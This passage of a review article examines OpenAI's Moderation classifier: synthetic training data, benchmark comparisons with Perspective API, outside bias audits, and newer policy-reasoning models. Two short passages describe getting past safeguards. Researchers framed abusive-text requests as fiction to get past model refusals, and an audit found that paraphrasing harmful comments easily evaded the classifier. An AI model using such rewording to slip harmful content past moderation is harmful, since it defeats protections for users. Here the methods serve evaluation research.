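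| Classifier and dataset | Real only | + first generated set | + checked rewrites | + unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checked rewrites gave higher overall F1 scores than unchecked ones every time. Adding unchecked rewrites to the first generated set raised the score once, left it unchanged twice and lowered it once. OpenAI's unreviewed data had a worse effect, but its classifier already had far more than 600 good examples per class.

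The best amount of synthetic text is hard to determine. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, added paraphrases of rare toxic messages to a set of gaming chats. The average F1 across six classes was 0.597 with no synthetic text, 0.623 when it made up 5% of the training data, and 0.585 at 10%. Pulipaka concludes that 5% is the best share, but the differences could easily be noise, because the test set contained only eight threats and three extremist messages, and each of those classes counted for a sixth of the score.

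Generated abuse may also be too repetitive. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, studied detoxification, which means rewriting toxic text politely rather than classifying it. They had language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences and negative film reviews, then trained other models to reverse the process. The model trained on human-written toxic text scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, fluency and preserved meaning, while those trained on synthetic text scored between 0.322 and 0.459.

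Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets contained 293 to 386. One generator used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. Yet the number of different insults explains the scores poorly. The best synthetic set had only 310, while one with 386 scored just 0.338. Sets based on film reviews did worst mainly because the rewritten sentences strayed from the original meaning, which would not be a problem for a classifier. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), an earlier study of hate speech detection, generated tweets introduced hateful words that were missing from the original data, and the detectors improved considerably. Generated text can therefore widen a small dataset's vocabulary even when its own vocabulary is narrower than that of a large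 human dataset.

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make generated hate more varied by asking eight language models to write as 2,285 characters, each expressing positive and negative views of 34 identity groups. Many of the characters came from descriptions of people who had posted hateful messages on the forum 4chan. Six automated judges labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four labelled it that way. In a check of 400 texts, these labels matched the majority view of three people 87% of the time.

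The researchers then trained a small classifier on a balanced set of 67,452 texts. Its F1 averaged 77.5 over four outside benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for OpenAI's Moderation endpoint. It scored higher than the endpoint on three of them and lower on HateXplain, a set of human-written posts (71.3 against 75.6). Language models wrote one of the three benchmarks where it scored higher, which favours a classifier trained on synthetic text, but it also had the higher average over the three human-written benchmarks. The endpoint was one of the six judges, so the new classifier learned partly from it. All four benchmarks contain far more hate than production traffic does, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary use.

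Variety seems to have contributed to the result. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, average F1 rose from 72.4 with one generator to 76.4 with eight. The same approach also helped with a cold start. The researchers generated only 540 examples about six newer subjects of hate, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and training on them raised an existing detector's F1 from 61.1 to 72.7.

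Many language models now refuse to write abusive text, which makes synthetic examples harder to produce. Zhang and colleagues presented their requests as fiction, but still got usable text for only 12.3% of prompts from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 99.2% from Llama 3.1 8B. The models that refuse least therefore have the most influence on the dataset. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) adds that models sometimes tone down abusive language when asked to explain it, and recommends human review of what they produce. Developers still use synthetic text where they have few alternatives. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes using it for categories where real examples are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for people to write.

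## Testing the finished classifier for accuracy and bias

Markov and colleagues compared their finished classifier with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, insults, threats and similar traits. Publishers and researchers had used Perspective widely since 2017.

### The comparison with Perspective API

The scores below are AUPRC. An asterisk means the service had no category closely matching the test label, so the developers used an approximate match.

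| Test set | Label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public set | Sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
| | Hateful | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| | Harassment | 0.390* | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| | Obscene | 0.950 | 0.835* |
| | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| TweetEval | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
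| | Offensive | 0.792* | 0.702* |
| Stormfront | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Reddit | Sexual | 0.896* | 0.942* |

OpenAI's classifier outperformed Perspective in all four categories on OpenAI's own test set but did worse on four of the five Jigsaw labels, even though its training data included about half of the Jigsaw dataset. Each service did better where the test labels followed its own definitions. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. OpenAI has no such category, so the developers used its harassment score instead. A rude comment that isn't aimed at anyone may be labeled toxic in Jigsaw's data but be acceptable under OpenAI's policy, in which case the classifier is counted as wrong for following that policy.

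Perspective had the same problem on OpenAI's test set. For sexual content, the developers took the highest of its scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation, so swearing with no sexual content could count as a false alarm. At least one other poor match, in the violence row, has no asterisk, even though the developers note in an appendix that Perspective's threat score doesn't cover graphic violence.

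TweetEval and Stormfront, the two hate datasets from outside both companies, are a fairer test. OpenAI's classifier was not trained on either. It led by 0.051 on TweetEval's 2,970 tweets and by 0.030 on Stormfront's 478 posts from a white supremacist forum. The developers give no margins of error, and a lead of 0.030 on so few posts could be due to chance.

OpenAI released a test set of 1,680 texts with the paper. The texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. The classifier's training data included both kinds of text, labelled under the same taxonomy, so the test set resembles the training data in both content and category definitions. OpenAI also had a test set of production traffic but withheld it for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders can't check the classifier on the kind of text it was built for.

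Soon nobody will be able to rerun the Perspective half of the comparison either. The service still works in early December 2026, but it will close after 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw had already retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%. The same paper reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If that limit applied in 2022, it put Perspective at a disadvantage on any test text whose harmful part came later.

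### Weaknesses the developers acknowledge

Markov and colleagues write that the word "gay" may raise a text's hate score and the word "her" may raise its sexual score. They attribute this to social bias in text from the internet. Their paired templates reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. AUPRC can hide such errors because ranking every harmless text about gay people too high may barely change the overall score if those texts are a small part of the test set.

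Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English. Most production traffic was in English, and the developers had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. They planned to add more altered text to the training data because misspellings could still cause the classifier to make errors.

### What outside audits found

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive audit in *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. Two of their four datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain mostly explicit hate, while ToxiGen and SBIC concentrate on implicit hate, such as stereotypes expressed without slurs. The table gives the share of hateful texts that three of the services missed and the share of harmless texts they wrongly flagged.

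| Dataset | OpenAI: missed | OpenAI: false alarms | Amazon: missed | Amazon: false alarms | Perspective: missed | Perspective: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 8.9% | 41.1% | 20.0% | 44.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| Civil Comments | 25.6% | 17.1% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| ToxiGen | 33.2% | 5.6% | 51.9% | 7.2% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| SBIC | 53.4% | 9.0% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

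The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI's classifier on ToxiGen is probably wrong. The paper also reports an accuracy of 70.3% on this dataset, half of which is hateful. With a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, that accuracy implies that the classifier missed about 54% of the hate, and the reported F1 score implies the same figure. The classifier therefore seems to have missed about half of the hate in both datasets of implicit hate.

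On HateXplain, the classifier made the opposite mistake, catching nearly all the hateful posts but also flagging two in five harmless ones. A classifier that relies heavily on particular words would produce this pattern, because it would catch slurs, miss stereotypes that contain none, and flag harmless posts that share words with hateful ones.

Some of these errors also depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's AUROC was 0.872, so the service ranked hateful texts above harmless ones much more reliably than its accuracy suggests. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts but also raised more false alarms.

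These rates do not show what precision a customer would get on live traffic, because the researchers balanced the datasets between hateful and harmless text. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's rates imply a precision of 81%. If only 0.17% of texts were hateful, as in the random sample of OpenAI's production traffic, the same rates would give a precision below 1%. Precision on live traffic is probably higher than that, since most harmless prompts look nothing like heated comments about race or religion, so the classifier should flag fewer of them by mistake.

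In the audit, the groups for which OpenAI's classifier performed worst varied by dataset. For text about LGBTQIA+ people, its score on a per-group version of AUROC was the lowest of eight groups on Civil Comments (0.72) but the highest of six on HateXplain (0.95).

#### The word-swap test

Such comparisons between groups are difficult to interpret because the texts about one group may be harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also tested for counterfactual bias by swapping the group named in a sentence. For example, if a sentence scores 0.10 with "straight" and 0.30 with "gay", the difference is −0.20. A negative average means sentences get higher hate scores when they name the marginalised group. The researchers used 34 word pairs in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

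OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five, but all five gave higher scores on average to words for LGBTQIA+ people. Skewed training data may be the cause, as it probably was for "all immigrants." Among the HateXplain sentences that the researchers used for swapping, 85% of those with neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate.

Group names still contributed to OpenAI's errors. To estimate how much each word added to a score, the researchers hid words and queried the service again. In ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". The last word helps reconcile the two results, because a classifier that raises the score for mentions of either Muslims or Christians will show little bias when one group is swapped for the other, even if it wrongly flags harmless sentences about both.

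Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of the errors by hand. They attributed 15% of OpenAI's false alarms to the mere mention of a group in a neutral sentence, and 12% to other descriptive statements. They judged another 10% to be actually hateful, so some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the datasets' labels. This part of the audit covered only misclassified texts, so it can't show how often group names helped the classifier label a text correctly.

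#### Fairness by another measure

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four moderation services and found OpenAI's the least fair. It tested text-moderation-007, the version before the current one, and found the largest gaps between comments about different sexual orientations. Its main measure, demographic parity, compares the share of comments that a service flags for each group. Even a perfect classifier would fail this test if comments about one group were toxic more often. OpenAI also did worst on a second measure, which accounts for how favourably a comment portrays the group, but an unfavourable comment is not necessarily toxic.

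Google's service was the fairest by these measures, but in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues it wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 77% in HateXplain. A service that flags nearly everything treats groups equally only because it wrongly flags most harmless text about all of them. The word-swap test gives better evidence of whether a group's name changes the score, but little evidence of how often harmless text about that group gets flagged.

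Achara and Chhabra also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, paraphrase comments from political forums on Reddit. Only 35% of the comments that OpenAI's service had originally flagged were still flagged after paraphrasing. In a manual check of 100 harmful comments, paraphrasing had made only 16 harmless. Most of the comments that lost their flags were therefore probably still harmful, which suggests that rewording harmful text was an easy way to evade the classifier.

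#### Television scripts

OpenAI's moderation can also flag fiction. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could write television scripts without triggering it. The study used 3,309 synopses for 100 popular US shows, and the system flagged a substantial share of them, according to a summary by Hartmann and colleagues. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reported that violence was a very frequent reason and that crime and horror shows were especially likely to trigger flags. In one case described in Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*, ChatGPT refused to write a script from a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode and displayed a policy warning.

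Many of these flags may be correct under OpenAI's definitions, as with the threat in a crime novel, and the mistake would be to block the text. A developer of screenwriting software could avoid much of the problem by setting a higher threshold for violence or ignoring that category.

### The current model

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a GPT-4o-based model that addressed the weakness in other languages. On an internal test in 40 languages, OpenAI reports a 42% improvement over text-moderation-007, with gains in 98% of the languages. The score for Telugu rose 6.4-fold. If that refers to AUPRC, the metric OpenAI used for this test, the old score was at most 0.16. In nine other languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Polish, the new model scored higher than the old one did in English. OpenAI has not released the test. It describes the test as hard, so the gains may not carry over to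 ordinary text.

The company also calibrated the new scores to reflect probability, so about 30% of texts that score 0.3 for violence should violate the policy. This makes thresholds easier to choose, but if a customer's traffic contains much less violence than the calibration text, a smaller share of its texts with that score would be violations.

OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers gives AUPRC scores for this model from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model in 2024. The document refers to the public test set from 2022, which may lead readers to compare the model with the original classifier.

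| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hateful (H) | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence (V) | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment (HR) | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm (SH) | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual, minors (S3) | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hateful threats (H2) | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Graphic violence (V2) | 0.606 | 0.822 |

The average of these eight scores rose from 0.753 to 0.837, mostly because of gains in harassment and the two violence categories. But the test labels have probably changed. The document also gives scores for five categories that did not exist in 2022, such as illicit advice (0.747) and instructions for self-harm (0.673). OpenAI must have added labels for these, and it may have revised the old labels to fit its new definitions. So the small drop for hate doesn't show that the new model is worse at finding it, and the large gain for harassment may partly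 reflect a clearer definition. The test texts had also been public for two years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them.

The document repeats the 2022 warning about bias and the earlier result for synthetic data, but adds no new measurements. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) measured bias in the current model and six other systems, using more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups. Most of the sentences were hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral.

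OpenAI's scores for the hateful sentences varied more than those of any other system. They averaged 0.814 for sentences about Christians and 0.417 for the same sentences about "woke people". Fasching and Lelkes treat this as inconsistency, but some of it may be deliberate, because OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not political opinion. Mistral's moderation service was far more consistent, mainly because it gave nearly every hateful sentence a score close to 1.

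OpenAI's model rarely flagged positive sentences, while Mistral's service and Perspective gave them average scores of around 0.1. This suggests that the current model relies less on group names alone than the early version that classified "black women." as hateful. However, simple praise is easier to recognize than a quotation or a reply to a racist comment. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, which many platforms would want to catch, also scored low, with an average of 0.03.

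### Classifying text against a written policy

Every version of the Moderation endpoint's classifier learns OpenAI's policy indirectly, from labelled examples. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, instead reason from a policy that the developer supplies, so the developer can change it without new labels or retraining.

Both models reached an F1 of 82.9% on the 2022 public test set, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 79.8% in its reasoning mode. OpenAI used its internal policies for this test and adapted one to reflect later changes. These results can't show which approach is more accurate, because the report gives no F1 for the Moderation endpoint's classifier, and F1 and AUPRC are different measures.

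OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The 2022 classifier's largest reported training set was within that range, with 60,000 labelled production texts. Reasoning about every text is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

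In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers like those behind the Moderation endpoint to select text that may be relevant, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner to examine it.

The earlier example of a million prompts containing 170 hateful threats shows why this can work. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would send 153 threats and about 10,000 harmless prompts to the slower model, or only about 1% of the traffic. If the slower model had the same error rates on those prompts, it would flag about 138 threats and 100 harmless prompts. Precision would rise from 1.5% to about 58%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

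In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the second model is more likely to flag harmless prompts that the first one flagged. The slower model also can't recover the 17 threats that the classifier missed. OpenAI therefore tunes the small classifiers for high recall and uses the reasoning model to remove their false alarms.
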